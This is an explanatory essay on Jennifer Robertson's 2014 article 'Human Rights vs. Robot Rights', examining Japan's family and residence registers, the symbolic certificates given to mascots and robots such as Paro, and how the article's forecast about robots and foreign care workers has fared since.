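# Jennifer Robertson's "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights: Forecasts from Japan" (2014)

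## Robots, family registers and residence certificates in Japan before 2014

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, of the University of Michigan, published "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights: Forecasts from Japan" in *Critical Asian Studies* in 2014. She had already written about Japanese humanoid robots in "Robo sapiens japanicus" (2007, in the same journal), on robots and the Japanese family, and "Gendering Humanoid Robots" (2010, in *Body & Society*), on how designers make robots male or female. The 2014 article is about civil status. Some Japanese roboticists and politicians wanted to make robots citizens, although Japan had a poor record on the rights of ethnic minorities and of foreign residents whose families had lived there for generations. Robertson asks what it would mean for citizenship and human rights if robots became citizens before those residents did.

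### An ageing country and a plan for household robots

In a 2010 essay for The American Interest, Robertson traced the Japanese enthusiasm for robots to demography. Over 21 percent of the country's nearly 127.7 million people were past 65, and the health ministry expected the population to drop below 90 million by 2055. Immigration could in principle have filled the gap, but estimates from 1995 suggested that Japan would need more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years just to keep its labour force from shrinking. Immigration on that scale did not happen. In a note to the 2014 article, Robertson puts immigrants and migrant workers at about 1.6 percent of Japan's population in 2012, compared with nearly 13 percent in the United States.

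Robertson explains this by saying that politicians discouraged immigration and that many Japanese, especially the elderly and conservative politicians, would rather have a robot than a foreign worker. A robot brings no cultural differences and, unlike a worker from elsewhere in East Asia, no memories of the war. She bases this on several years of conversations with roboticists, officials, company staff and consumers, and on survey data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, in which elderly people ranked robot carers below their own children but above foreigners. The survey is weak evidence because Robertson cites it second-hand, without the sample size or the wording of the question, and hardly any of the respondents can have had a robot carer.

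The government's plan for this future was Innovation 25. Shinzo Abe, who first became prime minister in 2006, promised it in a policy speech as a long-term strategy for medicine, engineering, information technology and other fields, according to *What is "Innovation 25"?* (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet). In *Message from Minister Takaichi, Minister of State for Innovation*, Sanae Takaichi, the minister in charge, presented innovation as a source of growth for a country whose population had begun to decline. On 26 February 2007 the Innovation 25 Strategy Council (2007) issued an interim report that, unusually for a government document, included a day in the life of the "Innove Family", an imagined household of 2025. The family's story comes straight after the minister's message, according to *Interim report of "Innovation 25"* by the council's chair, Kiyoshi Kurokawa.

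Robertson's 2010 essay explains how the robot was supposed to help such a family. It would do housework and watch small children and elderly in-laws, leaving the wife time to have more children, and the birth rate would recover. By her account, the plan set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. Kurokawa described the report's focus more broadly, as science, technology and the social system, so household robots are the part of a larger programme that Robertson chose to discuss. The Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back* sums up Abe's vision as "a nostalgic dream of the traditional extended family system", with robots added as members. Robertson also pointed to an option that most commentators overlooked, making better use of women's work. Women's participation in the labour force fell from 55 percent in 1965 to 49 percent in 2006.

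### The family register and the residence record

For the Japanese state, a family is an entry in the koseki, or family register. Article 6 of the *Family Register Act* (1947, English version from Japanese Law Translation) provides for one register per married couple and any children who share their surname. Municipal offices keep the registers and the Ministry of Justice sets the standards. In *The Robot Koseki*, law professor Colin Jones (2018) proposes using the system as a model for registering robots and lists what it records: births, deaths, disappearances, marriages, divorces, adoptions, changes of name and gender, the disinheriting of an heir, and the gain or loss of Japanese nationality. Families supply almost all of this information. Karl Jakob Krogness (2014) explains in *Jus Koseki* that the clerk checks whether the family has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the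 facts on it are true.

Only Japanese nationals can have an entry in the koseki, so the registers together list the country's citizens. They have done so since the first registration law of 1871, whose preamble described unregistered people as being "as if outside the nation". A child of a Japanese parent is entered through a birth notice, due within fourteen days. A foreigner who marries a Japanese citizen does not get an entry, and foreign relatives, in Jones's words, "only show up as marginal notations" in the register of the Japanese spouse or child. To get their own entry, they must naturalize and give up any other nationality. Adoption by Japanese parents does not directly give a foreigner an entry either, but it does lead to special rules on naturalization.

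Before the reforms of 1947, a foreigner who married a Japanese person could enter the spouse's register and become Japanese. The unit of registration was then the ie, a continuing household of several generations that people joined by birth, marriage or adoption. Krogness argues that this older logic still underlies the law. Japanese nationality formally passes by blood, but in practice a person becomes a documented citizen when a household reports that person as a member. He draws on the anthropologist Jane Bachnik, who found that kinship was only one of the ways in which an ie recruited people to carry it on. If he is right, membership of a Japanese household has always depended partly on whom the household chose to register, which makes the idea of a robot member a little less outlandish than it sounds.

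The registers have also excluded people on a large scale. During Japan's colonial rule, Koreans and Taiwanese had Japanese legal status through separate registers for the outer territories. David Chapman's *No More 'Aliens'* (2012) recounts that in April 1952 more than 600,000 former colonial subjects living in Japan lost that status and had to register as aliens. Most were Zainichi Koreans, people who had come or been brought to Japan under colonial rule, and their children. Each person's status depended on the register, regardless of ancestry. Jones notes that ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean or Taiwanese families also lost their nationality, while Koreans who had married into Japanese families kept it.

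The residence record (jūminhyō) is a simpler document that shows who lives at an address. For a long time the koseki also recorded this, because most people stayed in the ancestral home. After the war the population moved to the cities, and the government created a separate record in 1951. People now use it for most everyday dealings with public offices. Japanese citizens who are not listed in any koseki can vote only if they have a residence record, according to *Household Registration and Suffrage in Post World War II Japan* (2018).

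Until July 2012, foreigners in Japan could not have a residence record of their own, even though an address has nothing to do with nationality. Edward Crandall, a columnist for a newspaper in Saga, went to the city hall there to ask why (*Additional information on "Tama-Chan" and "Juuminhyou" Issue*, 2003). An official told him that the residence record drew on the koseki (family register), which foreigners did not have. They had a certificate of alien registration instead.

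Take a Japanese woman who marries an American, keeps her surname and has a child with him who bears it. The three live together. On her marriage she gets a new koseki of her own, and the child joins her in it. The family's papers look like this:

| Document | Before 9 July 2012 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Family register (koseki) | Mother and child; the husband appears in a note on the marriage | The same |
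| Residence record (jūminhyō) | Mother and child; the husband at most in the remarks field | All three |
| Papers for foreigners | Alien registration for the husband alone | A residence card for the husband |

Before the reform, anyone who looked at the residence record would have taken her for a single mother. Chapman quotes families who had similar trouble. A school would not accept a Chinese woman as her children's real mother. An American widower who had remarried discovered that his preschool-age daughter was officially the head of the household. A Korean woman born in Japan had to show her landlord a marriage certificate to convince him that she and her husband were married. Some towns eased the rule by listing foreign spouses in the remarks field, and Saga began telling foreign residents about this in August 2002, but it did not help foreigners without a Japanese spouse.

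The 2012 reform fixed only the problem in the middle row of the table. A school or landlord who asks for the koseki still sees a mother and child, with the husband mentioned in a note as a foreigner. He would have to become a Japanese citizen and give up his American citizenship to appear there as a full member of the family.

### A seal, a cartoon robot and three dolls

Japanese towns started giving imitation residence records to animals and cartoon characters before foreigners could get real ones. The best known went to a seal that appeared in a river in the Tokyo area in August 2002 and became popular with the public, who called it Tama-chan. In February 2003, Nishi Ward, a district of Yokohama, issued the seal a special residence certificate (tokubetsu jūminhyō), a publicity document made to resemble the real record. The ward wanted a mascot for its campaign to clean up the Katabira River.

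Some foreign residents protested. Later that month a group around Arudou Debito, a naturalized Japanese citizen and campaigner, dressed up as sea mammals, held a party on a riverbank in Yokohama and asked the ward to register foreigners on the same terms as Japanese residents. Chapman, who had studied the protest in an earlier paper, explains that the group objected to a system that excluded people who had lived in Japan and paid tax there for years, yet was open to a fellow "mammal" who paid none. An official telephoned to say that the ward could not register foreigners unless national law changed.

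The ward's written reply is the most useful document in the affair because it officially states the legal standing of such a certificate. Arudou published his own English translation of it next to Crandall's column. In the letter, dated 31 March 2003, the ward's head, Kimizuka Michinosuke, explained that the seal's certificate was "not one based upon" the law on residence records. The certificate therefore gave the seal no legal status as a resident, let alone as a citizen. The letter covers only one certificate from one ward, but the ward's excuse to the foreigners applies to every other town too. If a municipality cannot add a human taxpayer to the record without a change in national law, it cannot add a seal or a robot either. Kimizuka also conceded that excluding foreigners might become a big problem as Japan grew more international.

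The protesters knew the seal's certificate was a joke. Crandall wrote that everyone understood this, but that foreigners found it hard to laugh when an animal received, even in jest, a document the law denied them. The certificate hurt their standing, though it took no rights away from anyone.

The next recipient was Astro Boy, the robot hero of Tezuka Osamu's comics. Niiza City, north-west of central Tokyo, issued him a special residence certificate on 7 April 2003, the day he comes into being in the story. Tezuka's production company has a studio in the city, which still lists Astro Boy as a "special resident" who appears at festivals and helps promote the city. According to Isaac Alexander's *Astro Boy A Japanese Citizen?*, the certificate gave the studio's address and named a fictional scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, as head of the household. Alexander's piece is an example of how accounts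 of these certificates exaggerate them. Its text describes Astro Boy as registered as an "actual resident" of Niiza, which already overstates his status, and its headline raises the question of citizenship.

Other towns followed. Arudou (2010), in *More Juuminhyou idiocies*, lists residence certificates for the cartoon boy Crayon Shin-chan in 2004 and for Ku-chan, a sea otter in Kushiro, in 2009. In March 2008 the city of Seiyo prepared certificates for three surviving dolls from the more than 12,000 that Americans had sent to Japanese schools in 1927 as a gesture of friendship. Arudou (2008), in *Sankei*, reposted a newspaper report that described the dolls as gaining "citizenship" and put the word in quotation marks. A foreign woman living nearby, who had been married to a Japanese man for nine years but did not appear on his residence record, wrote to Arudou that she found the news "insulting,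 and frankly hurtful".

In January 2010 Itabashi, a ward of Tokyo, announced free residence certificates for dogs to encourage owners to register them. The law on rabies requires registration, but the ward estimated that only about 17,000 of its 50,000 dogs were registered. The postcard-sized certificate had a photograph and a space for the dog's "charm point". That same year the therapy robot Paro, built to look like a baby seal, received a document that Robertson described as a koseki in a talk reported by Kathleen McCoy (2016) in *Research*.

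By then the government had promised to put foreigners on the residence record by 2012. Arudou, writing about the dogs, called the promise "vaporware" and would not celebrate until the government kept it. On 9 July 2012, the government scrapped the alien registration system, which dated from 1947, and extended the residence record law to foreigners living legally in Japan for more than three months. It also raised the longest period of stay from three years to five. Foreign residents must still carry a card and face penalties if they cannot produce it.

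Chapman presents the change as the government's recognition, almost a decade later, of the problem that the seal protest had raised. This does not show that the protest helped bring about the change. He reports that the Ministry of Internal Affairs gave an administrative reason, which was that towns would get a better picture of families with more than one nationality.

The reform removed the protesters' strongest argument two years before Robertson's article appeared. In 2014 a foreign taxpayer in Yokohama could have a real residence record, while the seal's certificate had only been a souvenir. The koseki had not changed, so a Zainichi Korean whose grandparents had settled in Japan could marry a Japanese citizen, raise Japanese children and still be the only member of the family without a koseki entry.

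## What the 2014 article argues

Robertson compares residents in this position with household robots. Her argument runs through the article's abstract and notes, and through the talks and the essay in which she developed it. It has four steps:

1. The Japanese state promotes a way of life that relies on robots, partly so as not to rely on immigrants.
2. Officials and roboticists picture these robots as members of a Japanese household.
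3. In Japan, membership of a household is the route to civil status, and the koseki (family register) is the proof of it.
4. A robot can therefore enter the nation through a family, while a foreign resident whose family has lived in Japan for generations stays outside.

A longer version of the article became a chapter of Robertson's 2018 book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, titled "Robot Rights vs. Human Rights" in the contents list given by the University of Tokyo (2020). Rather than campaigning for robots, Robertson uses robotics to examine national membership, race, gender and disability, as Shibe and Tebble write in their review of the book for the Japan Society.

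### Robots as family

The economy ministry was funding humanoid robots well before Innovation 25. Its Humanoid Robotics Project ran from 1998 to 2002, followed by two more programmes in which universities, research institutes and companies worked on machines for housework and elder care. The ministry also hoped to export robots, and The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) reports its forecast that they would dominate world markets as Japanese cars once had. Abe's successors supported Innovation 25 with less enthusiasm, but the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of March 2011 brought new political support for rescue and care robots. By the time Robertson spoke at the Gender Bodies and Technology Conference (2014) in Virginia, Abe was back in office and funding robots for nursing and elder care.

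All this shows that the state wanted people to live with robots, but very few did. In her 2018 essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson writes that most robots were still prototypes that people encountered only under controlled conditions, in places like laboratories, showrooms and a few nursing homes. Publicity films usually speed up the robots' movements, sometimes by a factor of ten to thirty.

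Robertson's main evidence for the robot as a family member is the government's story of the Inobe family ("Innove" in the official English), in which a married couple lives with their children, parents and robots. In one picture, which Robertson showed in Virginia, a pink robot teaches geometry to one child, nurses another and does the laundry. The husband works at an office, while the wife works from home over a computer link. Robertson thinks "renovation" would be a better name for the plan than "innovation" because the plan restores the male-headed household.

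Robertson discusses women in connection with the household and the birth rate. Her notes give reasons other than housework for women's reluctance to marry and have children. Companies press women to retire early, and mothers who want to return to work find few full-time jobs. In Virginia she also cited the New Japan Women's Association, which blamed the low birth rate on the cost of education, the lack of public childcare and long working hours. A robot that does the laundry would not change any of these conditions. In the article's abstract, however, she contrasts the rights of robots with those of ethnic minorities and non-Japanese residents, not women.

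Her notes also draw on comics. Astro Boy's maker built him to replace a dead son, but rejected him when he realised that the robot would never grow up. A kinder scientist then adopted Astro Boy and built him a robot family. In another note, she observes that Japan had some 22 million pets and only 16.6 million children under fifteen, as SoftBank was preparing to sell Pepper, a household robot, for $1,900. Based on these figures, there may be a market for companions, though pets don't have civil status either.

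Americans, in Robertson's telling, were slower to see robots as family members. McCoy, reporting on her 2016 talk in Anchorage, describes a 2003 Honda advertisement that showed the robot Asimo in the middle of an American family. The public reacted angrily, fearing for jobs, and Honda withdrew it. Yet by 2016 Robertson had found a new picture of a smiling American family around its robot, and an American team had already introduced Jibo as "the first family robot". The idea of a robot as a relative is no longer specifically Japanese, if it ever was, though Japan has a national register of families and the United States does not.

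Robertson connects a robot's place in the household to civil status through the way Japanese families recruit members. In the talk, she compared the family to a small corporation, which may adopt an unrelated person to manage its affairs or a young couple to produce heirs. One of her notes extends this to robots, saying that an intelligent humanoid could in theory become the head of a household if no competent human was available. The law does not allow this. The old head of household controlled who could join the family and where its members lived, but the post-war reforms abolished the position. Jones explains that the "householder" in a register today is simply the person whose surname the family shares.

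### Paro's family register

Robertson's most concrete case is the therapy robot Paro, whose inventor, Takanori Shibata, was the other keynote speaker in Anchorage. According to McCoy's report, Robertson told the audience that the government had granted Paro a koseki (family register) in 2010, which listed Shibata as the legal father and 7 November 2010 as the date of birth. "By having a Japanese father, Paro is entitled to a koseki," she said, and she took this as confirmation that robots had "an avenue to citizenship". She contrasted this with the case of a young Korean man who marries into a Japanese family and becomes an addendum to its register.

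Two years later, in the essay, she called the episode "gimmicky" but still drew a different conclusion from it. Paro's koseki, she wrote, showed that the bond between humans and robots matters more than the difference in species, and that the ie (household) system shapes that bond.

Paro cannot have a legal koseki because the system covers only Japanese nationals, as slides by Japan's Ministry of Justice, *戸籍事務について* (2015), confirm. The original text of the Family Register Act, Japanese Law Translation's *戸籍法* (1947), sets out procedures for entries such as births, acknowledgements of a child and adoptions, all of which are for human beings. Registry offices can be strict even with babies. Jones mentions a father who went to court because an office would not accept "devil" as his child's name, and parents whose birth notice failed because they refused to tick the box on whether the child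 was born in wedlock. The Supreme Court sided with the registry in the second case.

Another problem with the remark about the Japanese father is that nationality passes from parent to child by law, and the register only records the result. Entering Shibata's name as the father does not make him the parent of a machine. Until the Supreme Court struck the rule down in June 2008, even a human child with a Japanese father did not become Japanese if the mother was foreign and unmarried at the birth, the father acknowledged the child only afterward, and the parents never married.

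It is also unclear who issued Paro's koseki. McCoy writes only "the government", and Robertson's essay does not name an issuer. No record has turned up from any public office, including that of Nanto, the city in Toyama prefecture where Paro's manufacturer is based. McCoy's report makes a legal error elsewhere, saying that foreign-born people cannot become citizens, when they can naturalize. The koseki was most likely a publicity document, like the special residence certificates that towns gave to cartoon characters, but this remains a guess until someone produces the original.

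The exaggeration grew as others repeated the story. Shibe and Tebble write of rules that "grant robots more civil rights than actual humans" and give as examples Paro, Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon, none of which has any civil rights.

If the document was symbolic, it opened no path to citizenship and did not put Paro legally ahead of any Korean resident. It still matters culturally, though more modestly, because whoever made it chose to show that Paro belonged by giving the robot a father and a place in a family register. That choice makes sense only where people already see the register as a sign of belonging, and foreign residents had good reason to notice that a robot had been given a place in it.

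Robertson's later claim about bonding is weaker, and her own example counts against it. The young Korean has married into the family, which is about as close a bond as a person can form with a household. He is still an addendum in the register because it follows nationality, regardless of how the family feels about him.

### The people left out

The situation of Zainichi Koreans illustrates the human side of the comparison, even without reference to Paro. Robertson puts their number at around 900,000 and counts them as Japan's largest ethnic minority. A third of them have become Japanese citizens. They can become citizens, then, but people whose grandparents were already living in Japan have to apply for a status that their neighbours' children get at birth.

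Japan's treatment of Japanese-Brazilians supports Robertson's emphasis on formal membership better than it supports her references to ethnic homogeneity. Some 1.5 million Brazilians descend from Japanese emigrants, mostly poor farmers whom the Japanese government had helped to leave. From 1990 Japan offered residence visas to these descendants, down to the emigrants' grandchildren, and by 2007 more than 300,000 Brazilians were living there. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the government paid those who were unemployed to go back to South America, on condition that they did not soon return on the same kind of visa. Although they had Japanese ancestry, they were not Japanese nationals, and the state treated them as foreign labour when jobs ran out.

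Foreign nurses and carers are the closest to a direct comparison with robots because they do the same work. Robertson writes in a note that the government's gruelling Japanese-language exam made it "virtually impossible" for trained Filipinos and Indonesians to find professional work in Japan. The obstacle was actually the national licensing exam, which they had to take in Japanese. Her claim was nearly true for nurses, since only three of 254 passed in 2010. But 36 of 95 foreign care workers passed their own exam in 2012, the first year they could take it. Robertson is right that the government set a high barrier in a field that was short of staff. She adds that the shortage existed because few Japanese wanted such badly paid work.

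The strongest evidence is a Supreme Court ruling from July 2014. The case concerned a Chinese woman in her eighties, a permanent resident born in Japan, whom the city of Oita had refused welfare in 2008. The court reversed a high court decision in her favour because the Public Assistance Act gives rights only to *kokumin*, or nationals. Foreigners could still receive welfare, and many did, since the health ministry had told local governments in 1954 to help them in the same way as citizens. But officials could decide whether to grant it, and foreigners had no legally enforceable right to it. Robertson cites a news report headlined "Foreign Residents Can't Claim Welfare Benefits".

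The constitution has the same difficulty. The English version of its chapter on rights uses "the people", but Jones points out that the Japanese text also uses *kokumin*, so the courts have had to decide how far those rights protect foreigners.

Robertson saw signs that Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted to tie rights more closely to the nation. She summarizes the party's 2012 draft constitution as treating human rights as granted by the state and rooted in its history, culture and tradition. The words about history and tradition actually come from the party's booklet explaining the draft, and the booklet objects to Western ideas of natural rights. Meanwhile, Japan's foreign ministry was declaring all human rights universal. Robertson also notes that the draft calls the household the "natural and basic unit of society". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has nearly the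 same phrase about the family, so this wording is weak evidence of a return to the ie. The draft's next sentence, which obliges family members to help one another, is stronger evidence. The draft was a party proposal with no legal force, so it shows only what leading politicians wanted.

### Ten laws for robots and two ideas of the self

Western discussions of robot ethics often begin with the three laws that Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 story. A robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Robertson sets beside them the ten laws that Tezuka Osamu wrote for the world of Astro Boy. She made her own translation. In the version that Jones gives, they come to this:

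1. Robots may not injure or kill humans.
2. They exist to serve humans.
3. They may make anything except money.
4. They may not go abroad without permission.
5. Male and female robots may not swap roles.
6. Robots may not alter their faces without permission.
7. A robot made as an adult may not become a child.
8. A robot may not rebuild another that humans have taken apart.
9. Robots may not damage homes or property.
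10. A robot must call the person who made it "father".

Tezuka's laws suit Robertson's argument because they belong to a society with borders, sexes, generations and families, whereas Asimov's would apply to any robot anywhere. Paro's document even follows Tezuka's tenth law by listing the inventor as father. In a note that echoes the fourth, Robertson explains that Paro can leave Japan because, unlike the household robot Wakamaru, it has no internet connection and is not a research platform. Jones, who has no stake in her argument, also finds Tezuka's laws in some ways closer to real regulation than Asimov's, because several deal with a robot's identity.

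The ten laws give robots no rights. They describe a servant who must look the same, stay put and honour a father. If household membership means this for a robot, it falls far short of citizenship. Jones found the laws in "The Blue Knight", a story about robots who rebel against their treatment by humans. His proposed robot register would likewise treat robots as "perpetual children", listing the maker, programmer, owner and user so that someone can always be held liable.

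Robertson also contrasts two ideas of the self. She observes that much Euro-American writing on robot rights is concerned with the point at which a robot would count as an independent, self-aware agent. She thinks this writing assumes a self that is single, rational and coherent. In Japan, she writes, the self is "partially porous, situational, relational, and interdependent". On this view, a robot might gain standing from its place among people, without first passing a test of consciousness. Some philosophers in Europe, including Mark Coeckelbergh, whom she cites, were defending a relational view of moral standing on other grounds.

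Robertson then qualifies the contrast. She says psychological anthropologists increasingly find that the relational self is normal in other cultures too. If so, the real difference is between how people everywhere live, including in Japan, and how Western theorists write about rights. Robertson does not always keep to this qualification. She told an audience in Virginia that the Japanese believe in a vital force in all things, organic and inorganic, which makes robots part of the living world. Shibe and Tebble criticise her book for such generalisations about "the Japanese". In any case, the belief gives no reason to prefer robots to Filipino nurses, because the vital force would be present in both.

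In the same talk, Robertson gave a good reason to distrust this kind of contrast. She had asked a roboticist at Keio University why robots did not replace the women who operate lifts in department stores, a job she already considered robotic. He dismissed the question as a Western idea and said that real women gave customers a feeling of hospitality. Robertson commented that Japanese scholars often call a subject Western to avoid it.

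### Rights for great apes

Robertson states in a note that New Zealand extended "human rights" to chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in 1999 and that Spain followed in 2008, as evidence that such rights were no longer limited to humans. Neither country did so. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act of 1999 forbids research, testing and teaching that uses great apes unless a senior official approves it for the good of the animal or its species. Campaigners had also asked for rights to life and to freedom from cruel treatment, but parliament did not grant them. In Spain, a parliamentary committee passed a non-binding resolution in June 2008 urging the government to support the Great Ape Project, which campaigns for such rights. Spain had still not turned the resolution into law when Robertson's article appeared six years later.

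## How the forecast has fared in Japan since 2014

Robertson set no date for the first robot citizen and wrote only of a "possibility", which makes her forecast hard to refute. But we can check two expectations behind it, that robots in Japan were moving toward legal status and that the country would use them to avoid taking in foreign workers. The target year of Innovation 25, 2025, has now passed.

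### A chatbot with a residence certificate

No known Japanese law gives a robot or an AI system civil status, and no known bill proposes to. The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 treats AI as a technology for the state to promote. It sets out responsibilities for public bodies, companies and researchers, and gives AI systems no standing.

The closest thing to a robot resident since 2014 is Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a talkative seven-year-old boy. Shibuya, a ward of central Tokyo, gave it a special residence certificate on 4 November 2017, according to AFP's *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017). It has no body, and people text with it on the messaging app LINE. Microsoft's *AI in Japan* (2017) says the company and the ward built it to help the ward's 224,000 people use local services and to give officials more information about public opinion. The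 ward told AFP that it granted the certificate to make local government feel more familiar, so that residents would speak up.

The document was of the same kind as the one issued for the seal in Yokohama, so it gave the chatbot publicity but no rights. Microsoft nevertheless wrote of "residency status". The World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017) also presented the chatbot as an example of AI gaining statuses once reserved for living beings, alongside Sophia, the robot that Saudi Arabia had declared a citizen a month earlier.

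A real seven-year-old with a foreign passport living in Shibuya in 2017 was better off than the chatbot, because the 2012 reform had already given such children a genuine jūminhyō (residence record). Neither the child nor the chatbot was listed in a koseki (family register).

### Do Japanese people prefer robots to foreign carers?

Robertson's abstract relies on nationwide surveys that she says suggest Japanese people are more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers. Others have often repeated this claim, but it is hard to trace.

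One of Robertson's notes cites "Yamazaki 2006" and "Cabinet Office 2013". The first is Takashi Yamazaki's article on admitting foreign workers to nursing and care. The anthropologist James Wright (2019) cites it as an example of Robertson's evidence that much of the public opposed foreign carers, and adds that she warned that such surveys can be used to manipulate opinion. The second may be a government poll on care robots released in September 2013. Masaharu Aoyama (2013), of the NLI Research Institute, reports that of 1,842 people polled, 31.9 percent knew what a care robot was and another 41.9 percent had only heard of one.

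If that identification is right, one source was about foreigners and the other about robots, and the preference was inferred from the two together. Only the economy ministry ranking that Robertson cited in 2010 compares foreigners and robots directly.

A private survey from the same period shows how much the wording matters. Orix Living, which runs care homes, asked 1,238 people aged 40 or over online whether they would want physical care from a robot if they needed care. It published the results, with earlier years for comparison, in *「介護の日」(11月11日)に合わせ第6回「介護に関する意識調査」* (2013). *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers*, from the website Nippon.com, gives the figures for a later round.

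| Physical care from a robot | 2011 | 2013 | Later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would actively like it | 7.4% | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Would accept it if recommended | 71.6% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| Would not want it | 21.1% | 17.5% | 14.7% |

The headline figure of "over 80 percent" combines the first two rows, but most of those people were only willing to go along with a recommendation. When asked why, 56.6 percent of the favourable group in 2013 said they would not have to worry about a robot's feelings. Another 30 percent said they would prefer human hands but felt awkward about imposing on someone. That awkwardness would arise with a Japanese carer too. The survey had no question about foreign carers, so it cannot show that anyone preferred a robot to a foreign carer.

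A 2021 survey of residents in the Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Fukuoka areas casts some doubt on Robertson's suggestion that the elderly in particular would rather have a robot than a foreign carer. Dai Erbiao (2023) analysed the survey in *外国人介護労働者に対する日本人の態度に影響を与える要因*. Older respondents were more favourable than younger ones on three of its four questions about foreign carers, and people with more education or more international contact were more favourable on all four. However, the respondents were city dwellers, and the survey came fifteen years after Yamazaki's article, so opinion may have changed in between.

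Wright heard something similar in the care home where he did his fieldwork. Many of the roboticists he met thought foreign workers would be difficult to integrate into Japanese care, but far fewer of the home's carers and residents did. He also cites surveys that found Japanese people about as enthusiastic about robots as people in other rich countries. Still, several of his informants said foreign carers could not be fully accepted because they did not know the old Japanese songs, which matter in a home with regular karaoke. The home's manager hoped that Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, would sing local songs or the national anthem, but the trial model did not let staff choose what it sang.

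### The migrants came anyway

Robertson was right that some politicians wanted robots in place of migrants. Vogt and Koenig (2021) describe an interview from February 2006, a year before the Innovation 25 report, in which a senior member of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party insisted that Japan would not need foreign labour because its success with robots would prevent any shortage of carers. In the Innovation 25 story, advanced surveillance catches a kidnapper whom Robertson called "suggestively foreign" in a passage Wright cites.

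The government then changed course under Shinzo Abe, the prime minister who had commissioned Innovation 25. In 2017 it created a residence status for qualified foreign care workers and opened its technical trainee programme to care. In December 2018 parliament passed a law creating the Specified Skilled Worker visa, which began in April 2019 for fields short of labour. Abe insisted that this was not an immigration policy, but the first five-year plan allowed for up to 60,000 care workers, more than in any other field. In 2024 the government raised the ceiling for the next five years to 135,000. Since April 2025 these workers have also been able to provide care in people's homes, where Innovation 25 had imagined the Inobe family living with a robot.

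The Immigration Services Agency counted about 3.96 million foreign residents at the end of June 2025, roughly 3.2 percent of the population and double the 2012 figure of 1.6 percent in Robertson's note. Nearly 55,000 people held the Specified Skilled Worker visa for care work, not counting trainees and care workers on other visas.

Koudela (2019) made a similar forecast in *Robots Instead of Immigrants*. He argued that ideas of ethnic homogeneity would keep Japan opposed to immigration in its long-term plans, and that robots would fill the gaps and leave people more isolated. The article came out the year the new visa began. Demand for carers has been stronger than he allowed for and is still growing. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* cites a projected shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

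The terms of the visa fit Robertson's argument better than the numbers do. A care worker on the Specified Skilled Worker visa can normally stay for up to five years and cannot bring a spouse or children. To stay longer and bring a family, the worker has to pass the national care exam, in Japanese, and move to the status created in 2017. In 2024 parliament voted to replace the trainee programme, long notorious for abuse, with a new one from 2027 that gives workers more freedom to change employers. Japan has admitted many foreign carers, but mostly as temporary labour, much as it treated the Japanese-Brazilians.

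### Three robots in a care home

Wright's fieldwork is the best evidence of what happened when robots reached the people they were meant for. He spent three months with engineers running a large government project on care robots at a national research institute, then seven months in a public care home he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs.

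The home tried three robots: Hug, for lifting residents; Paro, the robot seal; and Pepper, for leading recreation. In a conversation with the anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright recalled that the staff rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the others. Hug had seemed the easiest to justify, since more than 80 percent of the staff reported back pain, but they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

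Paro was more popular, but residents needed supervision when using it. In a 2023 *MIT Technology Review* article, Wright described one resident who kept trying to strip off its fur and another who would not eat or go to bed without it. Pepper was supposed to free up carers' time, but when it led an exercise session, a carer had to stand beside it, repeating its instructions and copying its movements so that residents would join in.

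Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's list of the other work the robots required. Staff had to move, clean and maintain them, start them up, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them in use and put them away. The list doesn't give hours, but Wright concludes that the robots increased both the staff's workload and the home's costs. The home kept none of the three robots. At several other homes that had bought care robots, he found that staff and residents had largely stopped using them within a few months.

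The staff were not hostile to machines in general. They kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors.

Beyond the failure of these three models, Wright objects to the idea of replacement itself. He argues that engineers treat care as a series of separate physical and verbal tasks, a view he calls "algorithmic care". When a robot takes over some of the tasks, people still have to do the rest and also look after the robot. Handling equipment replaces the skilled part of the job, which is talking with residents and getting to know them. He therefore rejects the choice between robots and migrants. If a robot does the talking and singing, the worker next to it needs less Japanese, so robots may make it easier to hire migrants, in jobs that are less skilled and less secure.

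That would reverse the first step of Robertson's argument, since using robots would bring in foreign workers. The prediction is based on one care home, and the large rise in foreign carers since 2019 doesn't prove it, because the new visas explain the rise well enough on their own.

A larger study supports part of Wright's account. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes research that compared Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots because of subsidies with homes that had no such incentive. Adoption raised total employment by about 26 percent and made staff easier to keep. All of the added jobs were non-regular, often part-time. The researchers are more optimistic about robots than Wright and think the machines may improve the quality of care. But they also found more people working alongside the robots, and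 the added jobs had the kind of contract he worried about.

Wright told Danely that the Inobe family's future had "not yet come to fruition". He was surprised by how few of the engineers had shared the government's vision, which came with the funding. Most of them wanted to get on with their own projects.

### Robertson's book and later ethnography

By 2018 Robertson had become more sceptical about robots. The closing chapter of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* is called "Robot Reality Check", and according to the University of Michigan's summary, she also criticises press releases that oversell the robots. She describes the Inobe household as "retro-tech", meaning advanced technology in the service of traditional values.

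This shift supports her account of Japanese politics but weakens the forecast. If real robots can do little, it is more plausible that officials cared about the family in the picture rather than the robot. But a prototype that needs a person to supervise it is an unlikely candidate for citizenship, and in the chapter on rights Robertson has to rely on comics and ceremonial documents to make it seem like a candidate.

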